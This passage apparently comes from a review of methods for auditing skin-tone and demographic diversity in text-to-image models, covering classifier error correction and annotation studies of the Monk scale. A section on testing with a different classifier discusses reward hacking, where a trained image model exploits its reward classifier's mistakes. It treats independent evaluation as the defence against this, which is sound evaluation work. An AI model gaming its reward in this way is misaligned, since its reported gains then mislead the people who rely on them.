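An even spread is only one possible target. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, trained a model towards a target of 75% young and 25% old people while balancing gender and race. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, let the user choose the target and steer the model with prompts alone.

If a user asks for pictures of doctors that match the profession's racial makeup in the US, GPT-4o looks up the shares and returns them with its sources and a confidence score. The system then divides the pictures among prompts such as "a doctor who is Asian". For prompts without reliable statistics, such as "a smiling person", it gives each of the six Fitzpatrick types an equal share by default.

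Nizam and Davis tested 30 occupations and six other descriptions, and their main experiment used 6,600 pictures. For each occupation, they generated 50 pictures with the original prompt and 50 for each of three targets: even, moderately skewed and extreme. Software measured each face's typology angle, converted it to a Fitzpatrick type and merged the types into light, medium and dark. The error is the sum of squared differences between the measured and target shares.

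With the original prompts, Fitzpatrick types V and VI made up under 2% of people in high-status jobs and over 48% in low-status jobs. With the even target, their share in high-status jobs rose to 30%. Nizam and Davis also compared their system with three earlier methods:

| Error against an even spread of skin tones | High-status jobs | Moderate-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
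| Original prompts | 0.179 | 0.122 | 0.087 |
| EntiGen | 0.305 | 0.294 | 0.535 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.344 | 0.274 | 0.388 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.170 |
| Nizam and Davis | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.039 |

EntiGen and ITI-GEN did worse than no intervention because they overshot. With EntiGen, 77% to 93% of the people had dark skin, depending on the job's status. EntiGen would have ranked highly in an audit that only counted dark-skinned people. Nizam and Davis suggest that captions in the training data mention dark skin more often than light skin, so models respond more strongly to requests for dark skin.

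The low errors of Nizam and Davis's own system are hard to interpret because, for occupations, it aims for equal numbers of each racial group that GPT-4o returns, while the error measures distance from equal numbers of each skin tone. If GPT-4o returns White, Asian and Black, and the model draws the White and Asian people with light skin and the Black people with dark skin, the pictures match the requested races exactly, but two thirds of the people are light-skinned and none are medium. The error is then 0.22, worse than the average of 0.129 for the original prompts. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that race and skin tone don't match one to one, and they don't claim to produce a correct racial composition.

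Their extreme target was 80% Black, 10% Indian, 5% White and 5% Asian people in high-status jobs. Of the 50 pictures, 43 measured as type VI, the darkest, and none as type IV or V. Only ten pictures were of people from the other groups, so at least 33 of the 40 Black people measured as type VI. Nizam and Davis present the shift as evidence that users can control the output. It also suggests that the model draws nearly all Black people with very dark skin, so a user who asks for more Black people gets little of the variation in their skin tone.

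An explicit target is still an improvement, because others can see it and object to it. Nizam and Davis warn that users could also choose targets that exclude people. *DebiasPI* (2025) describes a similar system and imagines a newsroom editor using it. It warns that the classifier may be unreliable, which matters because the user depends on it to judge whether the pictures meet the target.

### Testing with a different classifier

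Training with one classifier and testing with another helps guard against reward hacking. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, used their own classifier, SpaFreq, for both. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to vary gender, age and race, and its score on their diversity index rose from 0.521 to 0.677. Because the reward and the index rose together, they conclude that they avoided reward hacking. But SpaFreq's labels determine both, so both could rise even if the model were exploiting SpaFreq's mistakes. SpaFreq labelled race correctly in 92% of 518 generated pictures. This is good evidence that it works on ordinary pictures, but gives less assurance about pictures from a model trained on its labels.

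Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, ran a better test. They trained the same image model with CLIP and tested it with FairFace and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. CLIP scores each picture on five race categories. For a set of pictures, the reward takes the highest score in each category and adds them up:

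G = max(White) + max(Black) + max(Asian) + max(Indian) + max(Latino)

A second convincing White face adds very little, while the first convincing Indian face adds a lot. The fairness score pools the pictures for 200 occupations. It is 1 when the five categories are equally common and 0 when every picture is in the same category.

| Classifier | Use | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
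| CLIP | Training and testing | 0.423 | 0.659 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Testing only | 0.286 | 0.644 |
| FairFace | Testing only | 0.494 | 0.771 |

The gains are larger with the two classifiers not used in training, which is good evidence that the model did more than exploit CLIP's mistakes. But when Onoda and colleagues increased the number of pictures that the reward compares from five to 13, the CLIP score rose from 0.664 to 0.703, while the Qwen score fell from 0.642 to 0.629 and the FairFace score fell from 0.773 to 0.759. These falls are small and come from single training runs, but a team that tested only with CLIP would have seen an improvement that the other two scores don't show.

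The FairFace classifier isn't fully independent of the reward either. Onoda and colleagues used labelled FairFace photographs to choose the written descriptions of each race that CLIP compares images with. The CLIP reward and the FairFace classifier may therefore both reflect the FairFace crowdworkers' ideas of what each race looks like.

This race reward also includes skin tone. The descriptions for the Black category include "a portrait of a dark-skinned Black person", and one for the White category mentions light skin. Because the reward uses only the highest score in each category, it favours the faces that CLIP scores as most typical, so an image of a light-skinned Black person may score lower than one of a dark-skinned Black person. After training, the classifiers agreed with each other more often, with kappas of 0.49 to 0.56 instead of 0.37 to 0.45. Onoda and colleagues take this as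 a sign that CLIP training didn't make the classifiers disagree more, but more stereotypical faces would also raise agreement.

The pooled score overstates the improvement for individual prompts. FairFace's labels covered all five categories in 19% of the 16-picture sets, up from 9%. A model that drew every category with equal probability would reach 86%. The gain also shrank when the researchers reworded the prompts. The FairFace score rose by about 0.12 with "a professional headshot of" before the occupation, compared with 0.28 for the original wording.

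Another experiment trained the image model FLUX.1-dev to balance gender in its images. Before training, the model drew 91% women for prompts about a person with no stated job and 65% men for prompts about occupations. Training on the prompts with no stated job made the mix of genders more varied for those prompts but left the share of men in the occupations at 65%. Training on a different set of occupations instead improved gender balance in the test occupations.

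### Checking the gains with people

Onoda and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work. *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) compares GPT-4o's labels with those of two people, who labelled the gender, ethnicity and apparent age of all 1,200 pictures. Such a comparison can reveal a classifier's mistakes, but not whether the categories leave out differences that matter.

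A stronger test would show people sets of pictures from before and after training, without saying which was which, and ask which set had the wider variety of people. It would use new prompts and measure whether the faces within each race and gender had become more alike. It could also include a control that none of these experiments had, a model that draws similar faces in varied skin colours and has the same skin-tone score as the trained model. If people judged the trained model's pictures to be more varied than the control's, that would be good evidence of a gain in diversity beyond skin colour.

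## How classification errors change the measured diversity

Classifiers make mistakes that don't usually cancel out. An auditor who knows how often a classifier makes each kind of mistake can calculate the error in the count and sometimes correct it.

### From the true share to the measured share

Suppose a classifier sorts faces into "dark-skinned" and "other". Its sensitivity is the proportion of dark-skinned faces that it labels "dark-skinned", and its specificity is the proportion of other faces that it labels "other". The faces it labels "dark-skinned" are the dark-skinned ones it recognises plus the others it gets wrong, so

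measured share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

If 5% of the people in a model's images are dark-skinned, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 correctly labels 4% of all the people "dark-skinned" and wrongly adds another 4.75%. The measured share is 8.75%, and more than half of the people counted in it aren't dark-skinned. If the true share is 20%, the measured share is also 20%, because the classifier misses 4% of the people and wrongly adds 4%. If the true share is 50%, the measured share is 42.5%.

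This classifier therefore makes the least diverse models look better than they are. It also makes models look more alike. The true gap between the 5% model and the 20% model is 15 percentage points, but the measured gap is 11.25. If the error rates are the same for both models,

measured gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the factor is 0.75. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on AI-generated drug molecules, derives the same factor. As long as the factor is positive, the errors shrink a gap but don't reverse it.

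### Working backwards

Rearranging the first formula gives the true share:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. It works only if sensitivity and specificity do not add up to 1, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes. If they do, the classifier labels dark-skinned faces and other faces "dark-skinned" at the same rate, so the measured share is the same regardless of which faces the model generates.

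The correction is also unreliable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1. It divides by their sum minus 1, and dividing by a small number magnifies chance variation. With 100 images and a measured share of 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points. Dividing by 0.75 raises it to 5.3 points, and dividing by 0.2 raises it to 20.

The formula can give impossible answers. With the example classifier, a measured share of 3% gives an estimated true share of −2.7%. This could be due to chance, or the classifier's specificity on these images could be higher than 0.95.

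Very small measured shares are especially hard to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI programs that check other AI systems for faults, warns that a measured rate near zero is poor evidence of the true rate if the checker misses most cases. Google's classifier put 0.3% of the people in Imagen 3's profession pictures at the two darkest skin tones. Hardly any lighter faces can have been misclassified as very dark, but if the classifier recognised only one in five very dark faces, their true share could be as high as 1.5%.

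With more than two categories, the auditor needs a table showing how often the classifier gives each label to each kind of face, and must solve one equation per category. Ten skin tones require 90 error rates. The table is also useless if the classifier labels two kinds of face in nearly the same way. DALL-Eval's best skin-tone method labelled nearly every face 5 or 6, so an auditor can't recover the actual range of skin tones from its labels.

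### Accurate classifiers with large errors

In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) tested how much these errors matter in practice, using images from two face generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and from Stable Diffusion. They treated crowdworkers' labels as the truth for about 9,000 images from each face generator and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion.

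Their correction is called CLEAM, short for Classifier Error-Aware Measurement. For each measurement, they classified 30 batches of 400 images and averaged the measured shares. They then put the average into what is, for two categories, Rogan and Gladen's formula, with error rates from labelled photographs. These are some of the results:

| Images and category counted | Accuracy on that category / on the rest | True share | Measured | Corrected |
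| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StyleGAN2, women | 94.7% / 98.3% | 64.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| StyleGAN2, women, weaker classifier | 80.1% / 91.9% | 64.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| StyleGAN2, black hair | 86.9% / 88.5% | 64.3% | 59.9% | 64.1% |
| StyleGAN2, black hair, another classifier | 83.4% / 91.6% | 64.3% | 56.6% | 64.4% |
| Stable Diffusion, "an individual", women | 99.8% / 97.5% | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% |
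| Stable Diffusion, "a person", women | 99.8% / 97.5% | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% |

The weaker gender classifier is right about 86% of the time, but its errors make a set of images with a clear majority of women appear nearly evenly split between women and men.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to the error in a measured share. The two hair classifiers both average about 88% accuracy, but one misstates the share of images with black hair by 4.4 percentage points and the other by 7.7. According to the formula, the first should miss black hair in 8.4% of all images and wrongly report it in 4.1%, while the second should miss it in 10.7% and wrongly report it in 3.0%. The error depends on how far these two kinds of mistake offset each other, which depends on the true share as well as the classifier.

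Teo and colleagues express errors relative to the true share. By that measure, the average error fell from between 8% and 10% to about 1% for the two face generators, and from 5.75% to 0.44% for Stable Diffusion. A relative error can look large when the share is small. The largest one for Stable Diffusion, 9.14%, is a difference of 1.7 percentage points.

CLEAM's confidence intervals are less convincing. They are meant to contain the true share 95% of the time, but for the face generators only 11 of the 16 published intervals do, probably because they account for variation between batches of images but not for uncertainty in the classifier's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, uses the same correction but also varies the error rates, which it estimated from only 70 and 94 examples. Image auditors should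 probably vary the error rates too.

Teo and colleagues also question earlier work because some published improvements in fairness were smaller than the measurement errors they found. This seems too harsh when one classifier measured both models, since much of its error cancels out in the comparison. Their re-test of an earlier method supports this. The uncorrected share of women fell from 72.7% to 68.0%, and the corrected share from 73.8% to 69.0%, so the improvement was almost the same. For black hair, the correction raised both shares by about seven points but changed the improvement only from 1.3 to 1.8 points.

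Recent image audits have mostly checked their classifiers without correcting the counts. The correction has had more attention in research on language models that grade other models' answers, which has the same problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares it with an alternative called PPI++, which doesn't need error rates. People label a random sample of the images, and the auditor takes the share from those labels and adds the software's share for all the images minus its share for the sample. If people label 12% of the sample as dark-skinned, and the software labels 15% of the sample and 18% of all the images that way, the estimate is 12% + (18% − 15%) = 15%. When the software is inaccurate, PPI++ can give this adjustment less weight and rely more on the human labels.

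### How errors make uniform prompts look varied

Errors do much more damage to scores that count varied prompts, such as OpenAI's, which uses 20 images per prompt. Suppose all 20 people truly belong to the same category, and the classifier has an independent 5% chance of mislabelling each one. The chance that it makes at least one mistake is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Suppose a prompt produces 20 images that all belong to the same category, and a classifier has a 5% chance of mislabeling each one, independently of the others. There is a 64% chance that it mislabels at least one image, which makes the set look varied. With a 1% error rate, the chance is 18%.

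A 3% error rate could produce GPT-4o's reported 46% for gender even if no prompt really gave both men and women. But evenly spread errors can't be the whole explanation, because they would give an average entropy of about 0.16, and OpenAI reports 0.27. Entropy is less sensitive to a single mistake, since one wrong label in 20 raises a prompt's gender entropy only from 0 to 0.29.

The calculation assumes independent errors, but errors often won't be independent. Images from one prompt tend to look alike, so a classifier that mislabels one may mislabel many. If the classifier mislabeled half the images for a tenth of the prompts and none for the rest, the average error rate would still be 5%, but only about 10% of uniform prompts would look varied. Average accuracy therefore isn't enough to correct a heterogeneity score.

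An auditor could count the 20 images as varied only if the classifier labels at least three differently from the rest. With independent 5% errors, this lowers the share of uniform sets wrongly counted as varied from 64% to about 8%. It would also miss about two thirds of prompts for which the model generates a second group 10% of the time.

Classifier errors also distort scores of evenness. In *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo and Cheung (2021) found that less accurate classifiers made perfectly even sets of images look less even and sets with only one category look more varied, which they call the "pinching effect". The errors in the scores grew with the number of categories. On a scale from 0 to 1, even the most robust score they tested was off by an average of 0.02 with two categories and 0.12 with sixteen.

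### Error rates depend on the images

Suppose dark-skinned people make up 5% of the people in images from each of two generators, and the classifier's sensitivity is 0.80 for both. One generator makes evenly lit portraits, on which the classifier has a specificity of 0.95. The other makes portraits with dramatic shadows, which lower the specificity to 0.90. The measured shares are 8.75% and 13.5%. If the auditor corrects both with the error rates for evenly lit portraits, the results are 5% and 11.3%, and the second generator appears more than twice as diverse as the first.

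Teo and colleagues took their error rates from real photographs, and these rates were close to the ones they later measured on generated images. But their tests were unusually favourable. The face generators were trained on the same collection of celebrity photographs that the researchers used to train and test most of the classifiers. The Stable Diffusion images were high-quality pictures of faces, which the researchers converted to greyscale before classifying them.

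Results for CLIP suggest that error rates don't carry over easily from one set of images to another. Its reported accuracy on gender is 66% on photographs in Cho and colleagues' test, 87.2% on generated images in *BiasIG* (2026), and 99.9% on generated faces in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026). The last two papers report 71.4% and 95.3% on race. The studies may also differ in their categories and in how they used CLIP, but an auditor still couldn't know whether any of these figures would hold for a new generator.

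Error rates can also vary between groups within one set of images. Suppose half of the people in a model's images are women, and a classifier correctly labels the gender of every man, 98% of light-skinned women and 70% of dark-skinned women. The 30% error rate for dark-skinned women is within the range that *Gender Shades* found in 2018. If all the women are light-skinned, the measured share of women is 49%. If an update to the model makes half of the women dark-skinned, the measured share falls to 42%, and the model appears less gender-balanced even though only skin tone has changed.

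Training a model towards a better score can also change its pictures, so error rates from before the training may no longer apply.

Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, handled this problem better than most. They audited eight image generators with prompts for people showing different emotions, and tested the FairFace classifier separately for each emotion, using faces from the same generators. It correctly identified at least 97% of men and women under every emotion and rarely confused Asian and White faces. They therefore had good reason to think that a shift towards men in the angry pictures was real, and not caused by the classifier mistaking angry women for men.

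Testing in this way requires enough images of every group, including rare ones. If 0.3% of the people in a model's images have very dark skin, a random sample of 1,000 people contains about three of them. To get enough images, auditors name the group in the prompt, as Wei and colleagues did, and treat the prompt as the correct label.

### Checking software against people and prompts

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön also treated the race and gender requested in the prompt as the correct labels. They requested images of groups, such as three Black women, and kept 1,832 faces. FairFace matched the requested race for 95.7% of the faces and the requested gender for 99.7%. DeepFace matched race for 87.7% and gender for 92.7%.

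These figures probably overstate how well the classifiers work in an ordinary audit. The prompt "a Black woman" tends to produce a person who is easy to classify, whereas "a doctor" can produce one who is hard to classify. The test also left out Latino and Middle Eastern people, whom classifiers often confuse with other groups.

Treating the prompt as the correct label also assumes that the generator followed it. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, assumed instead that the classifier's labels were correct. When it labelled at least 9% of DALL·E 2's pictures for "black mail carrier" and "black crane operator" as white, they concluded that the generator had not followed the prompt. Either the generator or the classifier could have caused the mismatch, and someone has to look at the pictures to find out which.

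Naik and Nushi, both at Microsoft, did use human labels in an early comparison with software. For DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, they took 50 images of people per occupation and had three crowdworkers label each one. A label counted as the truth if at least two workers chose it, and they excluded images on which all three disagreed. Across occupations, the human and automated results had these correlations:

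| | DALL·E 2 | Stable Diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Black | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Aged 18–40 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Aged 40–60 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The correlations don't show that the software's measured shares are accurate. If the error rates are constant, the measured share is a straight-line function of the true share, so apart from chance variation the two correlate perfectly even if the classifier is poor. This would be true of the example classifier, which turns 5% into 8.75% and 50% into 42.5%.

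The comparison favoured the software in two other ways. Excluding the images on which people disagreed removed many of the hardest cases. The crowdworkers had seen 37 labelled examples from FairFace, the dataset the classifier was trained on. For races other than Black and White, there were too few images to calculate a correlation, and Naik and Nushi say that the software's performance on those groups remains unknown.

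*BiasIG* compared model labels with human labels more directly in 2026. Ten trained annotators of several ethnicities labelled 1,000 generated images spread across races, sexes and age groups. BLIP-2 matched their labels 97.4% of the time on sex but only 77.1% on race. InternVL, a newer vision-language model, matched them 100% of the time on sex and 74.3% on race. Further training raised InternVL's agreement on race to 98.6%, so a model can be trained to reproduce one panel's labels very closely.

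Many checks are much smaller. For *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of 8,100 images, one researcher checked 50 of DeepFace's gender labels and agreed with 48 (96%). If only about 12 of the 50 people were women and both mistakes were on women, the classifier would be wrong about one woman in six. That error rate would not overturn the audit's main finding. DeepFace labelled 76.4% of the people as men, and it would have had to mislabel more than half of the women to get that result from an even split. Classification errors could much more easily produce a difference of a few percentage points between two image models.

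A single accuracy figure also isn't enough to correct the measured diversity. For example, BLIP-2 matched hand labels on three skin tones 63.4% of the time, but that figure doesn't show which tones it confused.

### What the correction assumes

The correction formula assumes that every image has a true label and that all error comes from the classifier. In these tests, the "true" label for a generated person always comes from either the prompt or the opinion of some viewers.

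Even people can't reliably label faces from some groups. Wei and colleagues asked 19 people to identify the race of faces. The participants were 89% to 97% accurate for White, Black and Asian faces, but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern ones. Wei and colleagues concluded that these three categories are hard to judge from appearance alone, and merged them into "Others". This makes the labels more stable, but the audit can no longer detect when one of the three groups disappears. For example, a generator could replace every Indian person with a Latino one and get the same score.

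*BiasIG* reports that its retrained classifier surpasses human consensus in ambiguous cases. This claim is hard to interpret, because the annotators' agreed labels were the standard for judging the classifier.

If two panels of viewers label the same faces differently, correcting for classification errors can give two answers. Suppose software labels 15% of the people in a model's images Hispanic. Judged against one panel's labels, the software has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, which gives a corrected share of 15.4%. Judged against the other panel's labels, it has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90, which gives 10%. Both calculations are correct, but each estimates the share that its panel would label Hispanic, so labelling more images wouldn't reveal which share is the true one. The same applies to skin tone when annotators disagree about which step of the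 scale a face belongs to.

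## Annotation experiments on how people judge skin tone

To correct a skin-tone classifier's errors, auditors need good labels to compare its output with, and those labels usually come from people. Several research teams have tested how consistently people judge skin tone and what besides skin colour affects their answers.

### Annotators in six countries

In 2023, Google Research released Monk Skin Tone Examples (MST-E), a dataset for training and testing annotators. It contains 1,515 images and 31 videos of 19 people, who together cover all ten Monk tones. Each person posed in varied light within four hours, too short for a tan to develop. Ellis Monk, a co-author, decided each person's tone and chose the picture that showed it best. The researchers paired that picture with one in worse light.

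Five professional photographers in India and five in the United States labelled both sets of pictures. Google Research chose photographers because dermatologists in a pilot tended to guess at the skin under people's clothes. The median label from the photographers in India was within one tone of Monk's for 88.9% of the pictures, compared with 83.4% for those in the United States.

The two countries' labels differed significantly for three pictures. Two of these showed the same person. Photographers in India mostly placed that person at tones 3 to 5, while photographers in the United States mostly chose tones 5 to 7. Monk's label was 6. But Google Research made 36 comparisons, so one or two of the differences could easily be due to chance.

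The published test statistics suggest that photographers in India rated some people lighter than American photographers did, and others darker. The Americans leaned darker in 16 of 20 comparisons for people whom Monk placed at tones 1 to 5, but lighter in 10 of 12 for people at tones 7 to 10. The Americans seem to have used a narrower part of the scale, although the habits of one or two photographers could produce this pattern.

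Google Research then hired trained annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana, at a cost of about $780,000. Five annotators in each country labelled each picture. The median of all 25 labels was within one tone of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people pictured. On average it was 0.78 tones away, in good and bad light.

The labels differed significantly between the five countries, both for MST-E and for 86,809 faces from Open Images, a large public collection. Google Research doesn't say which countries' annotators chose lighter or darker tones, or by how much. Its main statistic for MST-E, Pillai's trace, was 1.97 out of a possible 4. Pillai's trace measures how well an annotator's country can be predicted from the labels, so a small but very consistent difference could produce a high value. The annotations are public, so other researchers could calculate the direction and size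 of the differences.

Google Research recommends at least ten labels per picture instead of the usual three, with two from each of five regions. It also suggests that developers consider hiring annotators from the region where their system will be used, if they know it.

### Why agreement can look better than it is

Google Research measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in labels that comes from real differences between the people pictured:

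r = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between annotators)

In the five countries, r was between 0.86 and 0.94 when calculated over all the pictures of each person. These values are high, but they depend on who is in the pictures. For example, if the people are spread evenly over ten tones, the variance between their tones is 8.25. If annotators' errors have a standard deviation of one tone, the variance between annotators is 1, and r is 8.25/(8.25 + 1), or 0.89.

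Generated people can vary much less in skin tone. In Balestri's audit, the people Google's model generated for "a person" had skin tones with a standard deviation of only 0.61 on the Monk scale. With so little variation, equally careful annotators would reach an r of about 0.27.

Averaging the labels of k annotators raises the reliability to

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

When r is 0.89, the average of three annotators' labels has a reliability of 0.96. When r is 0.27, reliability is only 0.53 with three annotators and 0.79 with ten. Ten labels per picture may therefore be too few for the models whose images vary least, the ones auditors most want to identify.

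Cu, Dundas and colleagues (2025) had three annotators label 810 images of 90 patients from a veterans' hospital in San Francisco on the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales. Each annotator was consistent from one rating to the next, but agreement between annotators was moderate to low. The patients' skin tones may have varied less than those in MST-E, or the annotators may have had less training, which might help explain the disagreement.

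Accepting any answer within one tone of Monk's label is also a lenient standard for an audit. Google grouped the ten tones into four bins for Imagen 3, and six of the tones border another bin, so an error of one tone can put a face in the wrong bin.

### Faces, scales and annotators' own skin

Barrett and colleagues found that only nine of the 50 computer-vision papers they reviewed described how annotators labelled skin tone, analysed the uncertainty and reported how many people had each tone. Four papers used racial terms as skin-tone categories, including one that sorted people into "Caucasians", "Yellows" and "Blacks".

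They also ran an experiment with 165 people in the United States. Participants marked the lightest and darkest plausible skin tones for each picture on a continuous bar, which showed either the Fitzpatrick or the Monk colours as a guide. The bar ran from light to dark for some participants and from dark to light for others. Some participants saw faces, and others saw medical pictures of skin conditions with little or no face visible.

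Participants agreed more about the faces. Neither the choice of scale nor its direction significantly affected agreement, but people generally gave narrower ranges when the scale started with dark skin. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar order made people think harder. Everyone completed the same kind of tutorial, so the experiment doesn't show how much the wording of instructions matters.

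Participants' own skin tone had no significant effect either. This is weak evidence, because 78% of them were White and few had dark skin.

Barrett and colleagues warn that a face also gives clues about race, and annotators could agree more about faces because they are all using those clues. Higher agreement alone therefore doesn't justify showing annotators the whole face. Testing this explanation requires a measurement of the skin that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

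### Comparing ratings with a colour meter

Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, measured the facial skin of four Black and four White people with a handheld colour meter that supplies its own light, and photographed each person with three cameras. Then 1,523 volunteers rated the photographs, about half of them on the Monk scale and half on a ten-step scale that the team had made from skin measurements.

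The volunteers mostly corrected for differences between cameras. Faces appeared about 23 units of lightness (L*) darker in photos from one camera than in photos from another. A real difference in skin lightness of that size would have changed the Monk ratings by about 2.7 tones, but the ratings differed by only 0.6. A program that reads pixel colours without correcting for exposure would have recorded the whole difference.

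Many cameras also detect faces and set the exposure, colour balance and focus accordingly, which a chart of plain colour patches can't test. Borek, Limbocker and Monk (2026) photographed people from across the Monk scale under controlled lighting to help develop test charts with realistic faces.

The volunteers' ratings depended much more on the race of the person in the photograph. They rated Black people 2.1 Monk tones darker than White people with the same measured lightness. Asian, Black, Hispanic and White volunteers all did this, and the brightness of the faces in the photographs doesn't explain it. The volunteers' own race mattered much less, with Black volunteers choosing about 0.3 tones lighter than White volunteers did.

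The figure of 2.1 tones is uncertain because it comes from eight faces, and only two pairs of Black and White people had similar measured lightness. But a similar effect appeared when 1,747 people rated their own skin. White participants rated theirs 1.2 Monk tones lighter than Black participants with the same measured lightness rated theirs.

Cook and colleagues use these results to dispute Google Research's claim that a more diverse set of annotators can overcome bias. Averaging over several groups reduces errors that differ between the groups, but not an error they all make. For example, ten annotators from five regions could all rate a Black man as darker than a White man with the same skin colour.

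Whether this is an error depends on what the label is for. An engineer testing a camera needs the actual colour of the skin, while an auditor of generated images wants to know what viewers see. If viewers see a figure as darker because they see him as Black, a label that records this describes their perception accurately.

Many auditors chose skin tone to avoid relying on race, but they can't do that with labels that depend partly on perceived race. A classifier trained on these labels would probably learn to judge skin tone the same way. It might put two figures with identical skin colour at tones 5 and 7, and an audit would then count them as different skin tones. At least for Black and White people, its labels would correlate more strongly with race than actual skin colour does.

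Cook and colleagues also found that the Monk scale's reference colours for tones 1 to 5, half of the scale, are lighter than the skin of every participant who rated themselves. Those participants had a measured lightness of about 30 to 70. People can still use the colours as relative positions, but a program that picks the nearest colour can't. When Google Research tried nearest-colour matching on MST-E, the results didn't agree well with Monk's labels, even with patches of skin cropped by hand.

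The setting affected self-ratings too. People rated themselves 0.7 tones lighter on the Monk scale when the scale appeared on a white background instead of a grey one, and the average self-rating differed by about 0.4 tones between two test sites. Some of the differences that Google Research found between countries could therefore come from screens or room lighting instead of culture. Testing annotators from several countries in the same room would help separate these causes.

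### Red and yellow skin

In *Beyond Skin Tone*, Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) argue that auditors should measure skin's hue angle as well as its lightness (L*). They classed skin as light if its L* was above 60 and as yellow if its hue angle was above 55°. In a collection of 30,000 celebrity photographs, 47% of the faces had light, red skin and only 6% had dark, yellow skin. Another collection had a similar imbalance, and two image generators trained on it reproduced that imbalance.

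Thong and colleagues also analysed 739 photographs taken in a controlled setting, whose subjects had reported their own ethnicity. Lightness alone separated the Black and White people well. Asian people were about as light as White and Latino people, but their skin was mostly on the yellow side, while the other two groups varied more in hue. They point out that someone who measured only lightness could cover the whole range by photographing only Black and White people.

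Hue can't replace a race label, since White and Latino people appear on both sides of the dividing line. But it is less sensitive than lightness to some changes in lighting. When Thong and colleagues used software to change the direction and strength of the light on a face, the skin's measured lightness changed by up to 6 units while its hue stayed stable. They didn't test changes in the light's colour, which would affect hue directly.

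Human ratings detect these differences in hue poorly. In Cook and colleagues' self-rating experiment, a 32° difference in hue changed a Monk rating by one tone, and the participants' hues spanned only about 45°. An auditor interested in hue has to measure it separately. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) does this by treating skin tone as a position in the three-dimensional CIELAB colour space instead of a step on a scale.

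Thong and colleagues also found that skin tone can affect gender labels. When they lightened the skin in celebrity photographs, the FairFace classifier's accuracy on men fell from 92.9% to 87.6%, while its accuracy on women stayed above 99%. In a set with equal numbers of men and women, this drop would raise the measured share of women from 53% to 56%. The editing software sometimes changed other details, so skin tone may not account for the whole effect.

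### The case for the Monk scale

Monk and Google judge the scale partly by whether people feel represented by it. In the American survey in *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive*, participants preferred Monk's scale to Fitzpatrick's, and the preference was especially strong among people with darker skin, people of colour and women. Participants felt about as well represented by Monk's ten tones as by the 40-shade cosmetics palette, so the compromise of using only ten seems to have sacrificed little.

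Google's *A closer look at the research* acknowledges that ten evenly spaced colours would be simpler, but argues that they would ignore how colourism has affected different communities. In it, Monk says the aim is "giving people something they can see themselves in". He told The Harvard Gazette that an image search for "cute babies" might return almost only white babies, a problem that a skin-tone scale can help detect. The scale also helps make diagnostic tools more accurate for patients with dark skin, according to Harvard Department of Sociology's *Ellis Monk's research highlighted in The Harvard Gazette* (2026).

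The mismatch with a colour meter matters less if the aim is for people to recognise themselves. But people's preferences also depend on how researchers present the scale. In Cook and colleagues' experiment, every racial group preferred the new scale to Monk's on a grey background. On a white background, Asian, Hispanic and White participants preferred Monk's, while Black participants still preferred the new one. Cook and colleagues were testing their own scale, but that doesn't explain why the background changed people's answers.

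The evidence that people feel represented by the scale also comes from the United States, and Monk designed it around skin tones in North and South America. Google said in 2022 that it planned to study how people in more countries interpret the scale.

### One standard or several

Suppose two auditors, one in Mumbai and one in Chicago, test different image generators by asking local people to label the skin tones in the pictures. The average is tone 4 in Mumbai and tone 6 in Chicago. The generator tested in Chicago may produce people with darker skin, or the two panels may use the scale differently. Google Research's photographers in India and the United States gave one person ratings about two tones apart, so the difference between panels could by itself produce a gap of this size.

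Training all annotators to match Monk's labels would make their results comparable. But their labels would then measure how well people in Mumbai had learned an American sociologist's reading of the scale, which may differ from how they would normally see the figures. Annotators would agree closely with Monk partly because the training had removed local differences.

Combining labels from several regions doesn't fully solve this, because the result depends on which regions the researchers include. Google Research's crowd annotators, for example, came from neither the United States nor China. The median can also be a tone that no annotator chose. If half choose tone 4 and half choose tone 6, the median is 5.

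It may be better for each local panel to label a shared set of pictures, such as MST-E, as well as the generated ones. If Mumbai's panel rates the shared pictures two tones lighter than Chicago's does, an auditor can correct for the difference when comparing the generators and still report each panel's own ratings. The correction may have to differ between light and dark skin, as the photographers' results suggest, and the 19 people pictured in MST-E are probably too few to estimate it well. It also can't resolve disagreements between panels about which of two figures is darker.

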